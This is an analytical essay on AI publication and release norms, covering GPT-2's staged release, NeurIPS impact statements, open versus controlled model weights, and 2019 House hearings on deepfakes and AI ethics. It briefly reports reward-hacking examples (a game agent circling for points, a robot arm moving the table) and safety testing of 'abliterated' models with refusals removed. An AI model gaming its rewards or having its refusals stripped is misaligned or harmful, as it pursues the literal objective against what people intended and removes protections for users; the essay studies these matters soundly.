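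Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that slowing a technique's move from laboratory result to convenient product could gain time, even when the technique was already known. People had been able to generate fairly realistic faces for over a year before websites let anyone do so instantly, without technical expertise. Once a tool is that easy to use, it is hard to withdraw, an effect they called the "access ratchet".

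Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged that two harmless results can become dangerous in combination, and that research often advances in small steps with no obvious place to stop. They also acknowledged that developers who ignore an agreement may gain an advantage over those who keep it. They did not say which research to withhold, but proposed funding for expert reviews and a proper system for vetting people who ask for access, which researchers were doing largely by searching for names on Google. They argued that better procedures might make research more open, because organizations were already withholding results on their own.

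### Why AI differs from a software flaw

OpenAI had called GPT-2's release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for giving a program's maker time to fix a flaw before making the flaw public. OpenAI's critics used the same comparison. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the comparison with software flaws fails at an important point. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers may well find the flaw anyway and programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

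Misuse of AI often has no such patch. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, exploiting the fact that people recognize one another by voice. No software maker can correct that, and people would lose something useful if they stopped trusting voices. There may also be nobody to warn. Partnership on AI's project web page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, noted that realistic fake video exploits a feature of human vision, which no company is responsible for fixing. Searching for the right people to notify could itself spread knowledge of the weakness.

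Software that detects synthetic material is the obvious substitute for a patch, but attackers can adapt to it. When Grover's makers used a detector to filter the articles it generated, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Detection can also be impractical, since catching the fake chief executive might have required monitoring everyone's calls.

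Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to matter most to people who could use a result but could not have produced it. Who those people are depends on what is published. A trained model helps people who could not afford to train it, while a new idea helps skilled researchers who had not quite reached it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so their conclusion is not a case for secrecy overall.

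They told researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else would publish the same work, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but not a way to predict what happens when one laboratory holds back and others don't, as OpenAI discovered when the Brown students published their copy.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford University, considered the same middle group and reached a different conclusion. It argued that sophisticated attackers could probably build their own models, so release mattered mainly for less capable attackers, from whom it expected spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests. It judged that the benefits of release outweighed these harms, partly because outsiders would find uses and faults that a few developers could not imagine. The disagreement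 therefore depends largely on how much damage the middle group can do, and a model that helped the same people attack a hospital's computers would change the calculation.

The debate took place in a fairly small circle. Crootof thanked OpenAI's Jack Clark and Miles Brundage for conversations or comments, as did Shevlane and Dafoe, and the Stanford report's acknowledgments include Clark. A legislator looking for a second opinion on GPT-2 would often have found people who had already talked to the company. This does not make their conclusions OpenAI's, and the Stanford report was quite critical of how developers controlled access.

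### Impact statements at a research conference

Conferences had a power over researchers that the Partnership lacked, because researchers need conferences to accept their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could also refer papers to a team of ethics experts. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) noted that official guidance was limited.

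Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with the share ranging from a quarter of theory papers to 1% of papers on social aspects of machine learning. Words related to "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, against 3.6 for words related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledged that counting words is a crude way to measure balance, but a separate close reading of 300 statements also found authors who left out negative effects or denied there were any.

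Authors had little reason to write better statements. NeurIPS set no standard of quality for them, and a researcher who discussed harm at length might embarrass an employer or a funder. About a third of the papers had authors from both industry and universities. In a survey, the great majority of authors said they had finished the statement within two hours, and almost half within one. Still, most authors made some attempt, and 16% of respondents sought outside help.

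In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included a question on whether they had discussed possible negative effects. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for other things.

The requirement could make researchers write about harm without changing what they released. A later author checklist came closer to a publication norm because it included a question on safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, though the guidelines called only for a good-faith effort. In its completed checklist, *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) says that access to some of its test materials will be restricted, including templates for persuading a model to give a wrong answer.

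### The Partnership's recommendations and their enforcement

The Partnership on AI held further consultations before it reported, including two public meetings in May 2020 with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute recommended requiring impact statements and allowing extra pages for them. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

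| Group | What the Partnership asked for | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report a paper's contribution and purpose, its likely consequences and the computing used; discuss consequences routinely | Employers and conferences, if they made it a condition |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early in a project; commend staff who identify harms | The leaders' own institutions |
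| Conferences and journals | Assess how well authors discuss consequences; review risky papers separately | Organizers and editors, by refusing a paper or asking for changes |

The separate review was the most ambitious proposal. Experts from several fields would decide whether a risky paper could appear with parts removed, in stages, or with its code available only to vetted people. The Partnership warned them not to rely solely on the risks that authors had listed, since this would penalize authors who disclosed risks honestly.

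Nobody could enforce these norms against a company that announced a system on its own website. The Partnership acknowledged that AI research sometimes bypassed peer review, and it left most questions about launching products for later work. It also suggested exploring an advisory body like the US board that advises on dangerous biological research. That model had limits too. The board had once recommended removing parts of a study but reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have followed its first recommendation.

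### From publishing models to controlling access

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of the best paper awards at NeurIPS in 2020, had the longest impact statement at the conference, at 4,337 words. OpenAI was unusually forthcoming by the conference's standards, although it offered the model itself only through an online interface.

Some synthetic media companies were already controlling their customers' access in 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone reported that Synthesia, a video company, worked only with closely vetted clients. Lyrebird made users speak particular phrases before it would clone a voice, which made it harder to copy someone without their consent. Offering a model through an interface let developers of general language models apply similar controls. They could decide who used the model, for what and at what price, and could change those terms later, whereas a decision to publish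 the model was irreversible.

Controlled access avoids much of the access ratchet, but it gives the developer power over its critics, because outsiders need permission from the company that sells the model to study it closely. The Stanford report warned that developers who chose their own early testers would face accusations of favouritism and of manipulating public opinion. Testers might also fear losing access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had worked under this kind of arrangement.

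The report proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or auditors from the federal government, decide who got early access. It also proposed giving auditors deeper access than customers, including to training data. Having a neutral party decide would address the conflict of interest directly, but someone would still have to fund the board and make companies obey it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggested that a company's own ethics board could review particular models and publications or commission outside reviews. Such a board's usefulness would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding. Governments later obtained early access to some models, which partly met the call for public auditors.

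### Release decisions in 2026

The choice between open and controlled release remained unsettled in 2026. The best models with downloadable weights came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the strongest public models, so a company that withheld its weights could expect others to publish something comparable fairly soon. Withholding them gained the company time, as it had for OpenAI with GPT-2, but a few months now mattered much more because the models were more capable.

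Some open developers had adopted parts of the earlier proposals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release process for Apertus, an open model developed with Swiss users in mind. The team tests every candidate by hand before release, the head of safety and security makes a recommendation, and independent evaluators get early access. For dangerous uses such as weapons and disinformation, the team also tests "abliterated" copies, from which it has removed the model's trained tendency to refuse. This is sensible because anyone who downloads the model can remove that tendency too. It also sets a harder standard than a company that offers its model only through an interface has to meet, since the open model must be safe without its refusals.

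Anthropic took the opposite approach, keeping its models' weights private and giving access through services it controlled. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full after a nine-month delay, but a company that sells access never has to publish its weights.

### Safety and competition as explanations

Safety and competition could each explain why leading developers became less open, and outsiders struggle to tell the two motives apart. Crootof used the term "pretext problem" for cases where a company exaggerates a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. The Partnership also found it hard to distinguish legitimate caution from the protection of valuable technology.

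The timing of the first restrictions suggests a safety motive more than a commercial one. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that it would publish less, a year before it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Grover's makers worked at a university and a nonprofit institute and had no obvious product to protect. A company concerned only with revenue would also be reluctant to hold back a finished product, because it would lose sales in the meantime. However, a delay has some competitive value because it keeps rivals from studying the model.

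Competition explains what happened after the first restrictions better than safety concerns do. After GPT-2, OpenAI published no language model with downloadable weights until August 2025. By then, other developers had long since published models stronger than GPT-3, so keeping its weights private no longer kept the capability from anyone. OpenAI may have seen no benefit in publishing an old model, but that is also a commercial reason. Safety and commercial interests conflict over the Partnership's request that researchers report how much computing they used. The figure helps outsiders estimate who could copy a dangerous system, but it also helps competitors estimate the cost of matching it.

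Competition can also explain openness. The Partnership noted that a company may gain market power by giving away technology that others then build on. A developer that is behind has more reason to do this than one with the best model to sell. If safety concerns alone drove release decisions, one would not expect openness to depend on a company's place in the market.

Competition therefore better explains the general decline, while safety explains some particular delays, especially those that cost the developer money. Online interfaces serve both purposes, so their use doesn't show which one motivated a developer. The choice of outside testers is better evidence. A company that withholds its weights for safety would lose little by letting a neutral board choose who examines the model, but a company protecting its reputation or technology would have reason to refuse.

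## The House hearing on deepfakes, 13 June 2019

Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, testified to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes on 13 June 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the two larger versions of GPT-2. The subject had become urgent because of a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, appeared to slur her words as if drunk. The video drew millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. Its maker had used crude manual editing rather than AI, so some people called it a "cheapfake". YouTube deleted the video, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread. The next presidential election was less than seventeen months away, and members worried about what a foreign government could do with better tools.

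Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, opened by playing examples of a cloned voice and a face swap. The committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), also records the attacks he feared before the election, including a troll farm using text-generating software to write false news faster than journalists could check it. Schiff was already worried about synthetic text before Clark spoke, and OpenAI had given a similar warning about GPT-2 in February.

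Clark was the only one of the four witnesses who worked for a company. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had started a media forensics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect altered images and video. Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, studied influence operations on social media. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, studied online abuse. She disclosed in her *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019) that she advised technology companies and sat on Twitter's safety council and a Facebook task force on intimate images. Nobody from Facebook, Twitter or YouTube testified, although members spent much of the morning discussing what those companies should do.

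### What Congress learned about GPT-2

Clark's written testimony described in some detail GPT-2 and the misuse OpenAI feared, including "troll-grade propaganda" for social networks. He added that the system had learned, without specific training, to translate crudely, summarize articles and answer simple questions. He admitted that the company was unsure how serious the threat was and did not know how to gather evidence about it systematically.

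Clark then described staged release and the research partnerships, calling them prototypes of new norms that OpenAI was "seeking to evangelize" among AI researchers and policy specialists. This was unusually candid, since any legislator who read it could see that he was promoting his employer's approach as well as describing it. He also suggested public funding for studies of how other fields, such as gene editing and nuclear weapons research, anticipate misuse of their work.

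Clark presented staged release as OpenAI's strategy since February, although the company had only begun to speak of it in May. He did not mention that Connor Leahy had announced a plan to publish his own copy of GPT-2, which a legislator would have wanted to know when judging whether withholding a model was useful. Clark did warn in general terms that controlling the spread of AI capabilities was "difficult-by-default".

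Members who only listened learned much less, because OpenAI's most relevant experience reached the committee only in writing. In his spoken statement, Clark mentioned software that imitates a person's writing and said that OpenAI had been thinking about different ways to release its technology. He did not name GPT-2 or say that OpenAI was holding a model back, and no member asked about synthetic text in two and a quarter hours. The Register, where Clark had once worked, published a detailed account, *'AI is not the cause, it’s an accelerant'*, which took its headline from him but did not mention GPT-2 either. The omission made some sense, since the hearing was mainly about video.

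### Clark's requests and his survey

Clark wanted steady public funding for detection research, partly to find out whether detectors could stay ahead of forgers. Software that makes fakes often learns by trying to fool a detector, so a better detector can help train it to make better fakes. He proposed combining detectors' results with other evidence, such as signs that an automated account had posted the item.

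Doermann, who was better placed than Clark to judge detection, broadly agreed with him. He told Representative Terri Sewell that, with the right hardware, he could tell in 15 or 20 minutes whether a video was fake, but that nobody could yet do this for everything people post. Simply compressing a video could destroy the traces a detector needs. AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* quoted him as saying "We don't have a general solution". In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2019) added that a high school student with an ordinary desktop computer and a graphics card could produce a high-quality fake overnight.

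Clark's main idea for social media platforms was provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and who had changed it. A phone could certify that a video came straight from its camera, and editing software could log each alteration. A platform could label material of unclear origin "information provenance unknown". He also suggested that platforms and news organizations privately train and share large systems for making and detecting fakes, so that they could anticipate future fakes.

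He asked the government for shared ways to measure synthetic media and for staff able to assess AI's progress in areas important to national security. He also asked for more money for DARPA's forensics programme, public competitions to build detection tools, and AI education for children and adults, citing a free online course from Finland. He suspected that governments would want to consider "large-scale regulation" as the technology developed, but thought that for now they should concentrate on giving people better information. This was a slight shift towards law, since in 2018 he had hoped that norms would prevent "reactive regulation". But he did not name a rule he would support or say how Congress could tell when regulation was needed.

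Several of these ideas had backers with no stake in OpenAI. Watts (2019), in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*, asked for digital signatures showing when and where a recording was made, and for clearer labels on synthetic material. Clark noted that some of his recommendations overlapped with those of Witness, a human rights group. That counts in his favour, but the proposals would have required very little of OpenAI. Most of the work would have fallen to platforms and government, and nothing on his list would have obliged a developer to do anything before releasing a model.

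Clark had also asked people in AI for their views and reported the common threads in 25 responses from industry, universities and other professions, including journalism. The respondents favoured tools to identify fakes, shared systems to authenticate recordings, and research on watermarks, which are marks that a program leaves in its output so that others can recognize it. They thought regulating basic AI research would be unproductive because such research has so many beneficial uses. Clark did not report how many people held each view or how he had reached the respondents. People in AI predictably dislike rules on AI research, and 25 volunteers are poor evidence of what a field thinks. But Clark gave the number of responses and presented the opinions as other people's, so a careful reader could discount them.

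Clark's advice on education faced a problem that Citron and the law professor Robert Chesney had named the "liar's dividend". As people learn that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can deny it more easily. Clark wrote that society would have to distrust digital media by default, unless it came with some sign of authenticity from a trustworthy source. Citron wanted the public to be "skeptical without being nihilistic", and Watts warned that people who cannot tell fact from fiction may come to believe nothing and lose interest in politics. Clark's footnote on Gabon, where suspicion of a government video had accompanied an attempted coup, supports their concern. Default distrust is reasonable if most honest recordings carry a reliable label, but in 2019 they did not, so default distrust would have helped liars first.

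### Citron's proposal on platform immunity

Citron wanted Congress to change the law on platforms' liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libelled in a Facebook post therefore generally cannot sue Facebook, although they could sue a newspaper that printed the same libel on its letters page. Citron said that courts had read the section so broadly that it protected even sites that encouraged people to post nude photographs of former partners. She told the committee that Congress had intended to encourage services to filter offensive material by protecting those that tried.

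She proposed keeping the immunity only for a service that "engages in reasonable content moderation practices." A court would examine the service's general approach to moderation rather than judge its decision about one video.

Citron's argument started from the victims. In April 2018 anonymous posters circulated a fake sex video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, alongside her home address. She received rape threats and withdrew from online platforms for several months. Such a victim can in theory sue the video's creator for defamation or for inflicting emotional distress, but a lawsuit is expensive, she may never find out who the creator was, and the creator may live abroad or have no money. The platform is easy to find and can limit the damage, but it is immune from liability. Citron did not want to ban the technology, which has good uses in art and satire.

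Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, asked what "reasonable" would mean, since he thought the platforms' filters were biased against conservatives. Citron replied that courts decide what is reasonable in every negligence case. Her reply addresses vagueness well but is weaker on bias, because a platform could have sound procedures overall and still apply them unevenly.

Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, was alarmed by Citron's opinion that the platforms should have taken down the Pelosi video. He worried about the long tradition of satirizing politicians, who he said richly deserve it. His time ran out before she could answer. When another member brought up a fake video of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Citron said the company was right to leave it up because it was satire. Watts would not have removed every fake either. He preferred that platforms send whatever was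 spreading fastest to human reviewers, then label it or limit its reach.

The constitutional limits are fairly clear in principle but much harder to apply to a video that is partly a joke and partly a smear. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court concluded that speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. But as Citron explained, all the justices accepted that legislators can regulate some harmful lies. Defamation and fraud are long-established examples.

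Citron's proposal might have changed less for the largest platforms than Himes feared. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about treating platforms as publishers, Citron corrected him, saying she wanted to make their immunity conditional on reasonable practices, which might be the ones they already used. At Clark's hearing in 2018, Ben Buchanan had worried about a similar arrangement, in which an industry's habits gain legal weight without being good enough. Citron's proposal would have put pressure mostly on sites that invited or ignored abuse. Still, she was asking Congress to weaken a legal protection that companies she advised valued highly, so it is hard to see her advice as a favour to them.

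### Liability and open source

Welch asked the other witnesses whether platforms should again have something like an editor's duty of care. Doermann thought it was too late for that. Clark agreed that controlling speech in this way would be very difficult, because people quickly set up new platforms to evade the rules on old ones. Welch then raised Citron's example of a fake video that wrecks a company's initial public offering, and asked who was responsible for allowing it online. Clark suggested authenticating content and users, and making users "culpable for certain types of content". When Welch pressed him on who would be liable, Clark answered, "I will defer to the lawyer." Citron said the creator of the deepfake would be liable, and that the platform had no liability under Section 230.

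Clark was right to leave a question of law to a law professor, but he had just offered a policy view that made users responsible. Neither Welch nor any witness in the exchange mentioned the software's developer, a subject on which OpenAI had knowledge and an interest to declare. Watts came closest to doing so later in the hearing, when he suggested going after companies that supply tools for malicious hacking and influence campaigns, though that would hardly have covered a research laboratory.

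Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, asked the witnesses whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source, meaning free for anyone to inspect, use and modify. Doermann said yes, arguing that adversaries would learn the techniques anyway and that the public needed the tools. His example was the DARPA programme, which develops ways to detect fakes, and there is a stronger case for publishing detection tools than for publishing tools that make fakes. Doermann treated the two alike, saying that they use the same technology. Stewart accepted the answer "with some hesitation". His main reason for accepting it was that he too thought adversaries would get the algorithms.

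Clark did not respond to the question, although it was the morning's best chance to explain why a developer might publish a model in stages. This is weak evidence that he was reluctant, because Stewart had ten seconds left when Stewart moved on to his next question. Staged release would also have done little about deepfake video by then. While preparing his testimony, Clark found so many free tools online, some of which ran in a web browser, that he did not explore the paid ones in detail.

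### Deepfake laws after the hearing

Congress legislated on deepfakes six months later, in the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 20 December 2019. WilmerHale, a law firm, described this as the first federal law on the subject in *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). Section 5709, now in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, with particular attention to China and Russia. The Director must also notify the intelligence committees of credible evidence that a foreign entity is aiming deepfakes at American elections, but only if the Director can attribute the campaign. This condition leaves a considerable gap, since Schiff had called attribution "a constant challenge".

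The section most resembles Watts's advice that government maintain intelligence on adversaries able to use deepfakes. It is narrower than his warning, because he thought the greatest threat might come from domestic private groups. It also covers "machine-generated text", which brings systems like GPT-2 within a law on deepfakes. Clark had written about synthetic text at much greater length than the other witnesses, but Schiff and Doermann also mentioned it.

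The wording came from Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat, whose *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–22* (Murphy, 2019) set out nearly the whole section a month after the hearing. Speaking for the amendment in the House, she called Schiff's hearing "illuminating and alarming". She said the witnesses had testified that anyone with a computer, internet access and technical skills could now make fabrications, which is close to a sentence in Citron's written statement. The hearing gave her material for the speech, but it is less clear whether it gave her the idea for the amendment. The amendment asked for "updated" assessments and recommendations, which suggests that legislators had sought earlier ones.

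Section 5724 of the same act authorized up to $5 million in prizes for technology that automatically detects manipulated media. Clark had suggested government-backed competitions in his written testimony, and thirteen days after the hearing Schiff introduced an intelligence bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 3494* (2019), whose list of sections includes a deepfake prize. Schiff's staff could easily have arrived at the idea without Clark, since the list places that prize directly after one for 5G wireless technology, and Will Hurd and Robin Kelly had also recommended prize competitions for AI in 2018.

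Clark's list is closest to U.S. Congress' *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), which became law on 23 December 2020. A generative adversarial network is a pair of programs that learn by competing, one making fakes and the other trying to spot them. The Act requires the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media, which may include work on detection, watermarking and public education. It also requires NIST to support research on measurement and standards, as Clark had recommended since 2018, and to consider working with industry on voluntary standards. Other witnesses had also called for some of this, Doermann for better detection and Watts for public awareness. Clark had stressed the need for long-term funding, but the Act doesn't specify an amount. Its findings mention fake videos, audio and photographs but not text, although some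 provisions are broad enough to cover any technology that synthesizes content.

The defence act for the following fiscal year required further studies. According to *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Department of Homeland Security must report every year for five years on the state of "digital content forgery technology". This resembles Clark's advice to keep track of what the technology can do. Another section, also in AGORA, orders the Defense Department to study the threat from foreign fakes of service members and their families. Watts had named military personnel overseas as prime targets, but he had asked for immediate plans to respond to such fakes rather than a study.

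All of these federal provisions assigned work to government agencies, and none imposed a duty on a company. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Congress repealed the requirement for annual updates to the intelligence report on deepfakes.

States were quicker to create penalties. Virginia made it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The law took effect on 1 July 2019, too soon for the June hearing to have prompted it. Texas banned publishing a deceptive video within 30 days of an election if the video was meant to influence the vote. WilmerHale reported that California let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and gave candidates a claim against people who maliciously spread unlabelled deepfakes of them near an election. These laws resemble Citron's advice. She wanted narrow rules against harmful impersonation and had suggested that creators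 disclose fakes much as campaigns disclose who paid for an advertisement.

Her advice also most closely matches the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without the subject's consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. At the hearing, Citron agreed with Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, that an American who made a video like the one of Ayyub would probably escape prosecution under the law at the time. She said she was helping to draft a narrow criminal law for such cases.

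However, Congress did not adopt her change to Section 230, which would have let a victim sue a platform whose moderation was unreasonable as a whole. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the victim instead asks the platform to remove a particular image and depends on a federal agency if the platform refuses. This is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, but it begins only after the image is online, and the victim gets no compensation from the platform. The Act makes the person who publishes the image criminally liable and requires the platform to remove it. It sets no safety requirements for developers of the software that generates such images.

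## The House hearing on AI's social effects, 26 June 2019

Thirteen days after the deepfakes hearing, Jack Clark testified to another House committee, the Science Committee, at a hearing on AI's societal and ethical implications. Two researchers who testified beside him wanted Congress to put legal duties on AI companies. The hearing lasted two hours, and sixteen members asked questions, compared with four at Clark's House hearing in April 2018.

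The House Science Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), introduces the other three witnesses. Meredith Whittaker had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies AI's social effects, after more than a decade in the technology industry. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate researcher at MIT and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had tested commercial facial analysis software and found large differences in accuracy by sex and skin colour. Georgia Tourassi directed a health data institute at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Clark was the only witness representing a company that built AI. The panel criticized Google, Amazon and IBM, which had no witnesses at the hearing.

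Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the committee, wanted ethics considered at every stage of AI research, Anderson (2019) reported for an association of computing researchers in *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI*. She complained that the Trump administration's AI plans treated ethics as an add-on. Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, said the committee would spend the next few months on a bipartisan bill for a national AI strategy.

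### "Good enough" AI and how it fails

Clark said AI's faults had suddenly become important because the technology was now "good enough" to use widely. In 2010, computers allowed five guesses at what an image showed were right about 72% of the time, and by 2017 they were right more than 97% of the time. Accuracy on a standard test of speech recognition rose from 84% in 2011 to 95% in 2017. Companies could now sell such systems, but Clark urged members to ask which people and which tasks they were good enough for.

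A program with a low average error rate can still fail often for one group. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) described tests of programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Error rates reached 47% for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but were below 1% for white men. She also described a transgender Uber driver who had to pass more than 100 identity checks in 18 months. Each check required the driver to pull over and take a photo of themselves, and Uber eventually suspended the driver over inconsistent photos.

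Clark divided AI's failures by cause. One kind, failures of process, comes from how people build and test a system. Google's photo application labelled a black man a gorilla, and Clark thought the company had probably gathered too little data and done too little testing. IBM's Watson sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, which he attributed to poorly chosen data and a bad procedure for collecting opinions on treatment.

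When a learning algorithm fails, it is often because the system does what its instructions reward rather than what people meant. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, which usually went with winning. Instead of racing, the program found a lagoon where it circled and hit the same targets repeatedly while its boat burned. A simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a hockey puck across a table moved the whole table. Systems can also be brittle. When researchers pasted an elephant into an ordinary photograph, image recognition software stopped recognizing other objects in the picture.

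Clark thought that failures of process were more common and more harmful at the time, but that failures of algorithms could become significant later. He described video recommendations as an example of both. A company rewards its system for keeping people watching, the system learns that showing extremist material sometimes achieves this, and the company does not study the effect on its users closely enough to notice.

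This division is useful, but the two categories overlap. Someone at OpenAI chose points as the boat's goal, so that failure was partly one of process. The label affects the remedy. If the process was bad, the developer could have done better and a legislator might hold it responsible, whereas a faulty algorithm seems like a reason to fund research. Clark's examples of purely bad process came from Google and IBM, while he classed OpenAI's own mishaps as problems with algorithms. That may simply be because OpenAI had no products on sale that could fail in public.

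### Clark's requests to the committee

Clark's main request was for a public service in which government staff would continually measure what AI systems could do, study their effects and forecast developments. Clark had spent more than two years gathering data on the use of AI for the AI Index and found the data "piecemeal and partial". Outsiders often had to rely on the seller's press release, a news story or a leak to learn that a company or agency was using a system.

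He was more specific than he had been in 2018, when he asked for measurement in general. He now wanted the government to keep testing for bias and other harmful failures in machine learning systems that were on sale or in use. NIST could assemble a set of tests from data that academics had already collected, covering many kinds of people and objects. He also wanted federal agencies to disclose more about the AI they bought and used, which would give researchers something to study.

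He also asked for new research funding rather than money taken from other sciences, and supported the proposed Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, partly because it would increase NIST's budget. He wanted universities, industry and government to write "playbooks" together to help developers avoid process failures. He also wanted grants that brought several disciplines together, and complained that some people considered 20 computer scientists and a lawyer an interdisciplinary project.

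Clark did not say what should happen to a product that failed NIST's tests. Publishing a bad result might deter buyers or embarrass the seller into fixing the product, but his plan allowed the seller to leave it unchanged. Congress gave NIST a formal role in AI in a law enacted at the start of 2021.

### Whittaker's case against self-regulation

Whittaker argued that the technology industry had largely regulated itself for two decades and that this had to end. Companies had responded to criticism with ethical principles and ethics boards. Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, welcomed these as a start but said she knew of none that a public body enforced. She warned that they could even delay regulation, because a company could admit a problem without giving up any power over it.

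Her main example was Google, which had promised in 2018 not to build technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of human rights. That same year, whistleblowers revealed that it was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google appears to have cancelled the project after protests by its workers and the public, but it never explained how the work had fitted its principles. This is good evidence that a company's promise may not restrain it, but not that the promise was useless, since human rights groups used Google's own words to criticize it.

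Whittaker also thought secrecy stopped outsiders from finding faults. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much home care chronically ill patients would receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because of an error, some patients could not get food when hungry or turn over in bed to avoid sores. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually audited the system. Whittaker wrote that the harm might have continued unnoticed without the lawsuit.

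She asked Congress for four things:

- a duty on companies and government agencies to assess an AI system's likely effects before using it, with a say for the people it would affect
- limits on trade secrecy and other legal claims that block oversight
- disclosure to consumers of which AI systems are involved in decisions about them, and who made them
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and for technology workers who refuse work on grounds of conscience

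Whittaker's institute had published a framework for the assessments in 2018, modelled partly on environmental reviews, and Canada had adopted it for government systems. She had a personal connection to the last request because she had helped organize worker protests at Google, which she disclosed in her testimony.

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked how companies could disclose their trade secrets without losing ground to China. Whittaker answered that she wanted companies to waive secrecy for independent auditors and for researchers studying bias, errors and the settings where customers used the technology, but did not want to "throw open the door" to everyone. In her written testimony, she had also suggested a simpler approach for government purchases, with the agency requiring the waiver before signing a contract.

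Her answer addresses most of McNerney's concern, because an auditor can examine a system under a confidentiality agreement. It is less clear how this would work for researchers in general, because someone would have to decide who counted as a researcher, and a company would have a strong incentive to argue that a particular critic did not.

Whittaker did not think that accurate, well-audited systems would solve everything. US immigration officers used a risk assessment algorithm to help decide whether to detain people or release them on bond. Their agency adjusted it several times, partly to counter the officers' harshness. In 2017, the agency changed it so that it could recommend only detention, a problem that no test for bias would have fixed. The number of immigrants detained without a criminal record more than tripled that year, to over 43,000, though the algorithm was probably only part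 of the cause, since the Trump administration had also tightened immigration enforcement.

### Buolamwini's tax and the Algorithmic Accountability Act

In January 2019, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate, published a study of Amazon's face-analysis software. The software made no errors on white men but got 31% of women of colour wrong. Two Amazon executives, including the company's vice president of global public policy, publicly attacked the work. Buolamwini wrote that their claims were verifiably false. They had complained, for example, that she had not made her methods available, though she had published them in 2017. More than 70 researchers signed a letter defending the study.

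Clark described the faults of AI systems, including OpenAI's, while Amazon's policy executive disputed evidence of a fault in a product. A legislator with no other source would have had trouble judging who was right.

Soon afterward, Amazon agreed to help fund research on fairness in AI through the National Science Foundation. The programme totalled $7.6 million, or 0.03% of Amazon's 2018 research and development spending. The foundation was to choose the projects without Amazon's input, but Buolamwini said the arrangement made her less inclined to apply. She wanted research on AI's harms to have public funding that did not depend on companies' goodwill.

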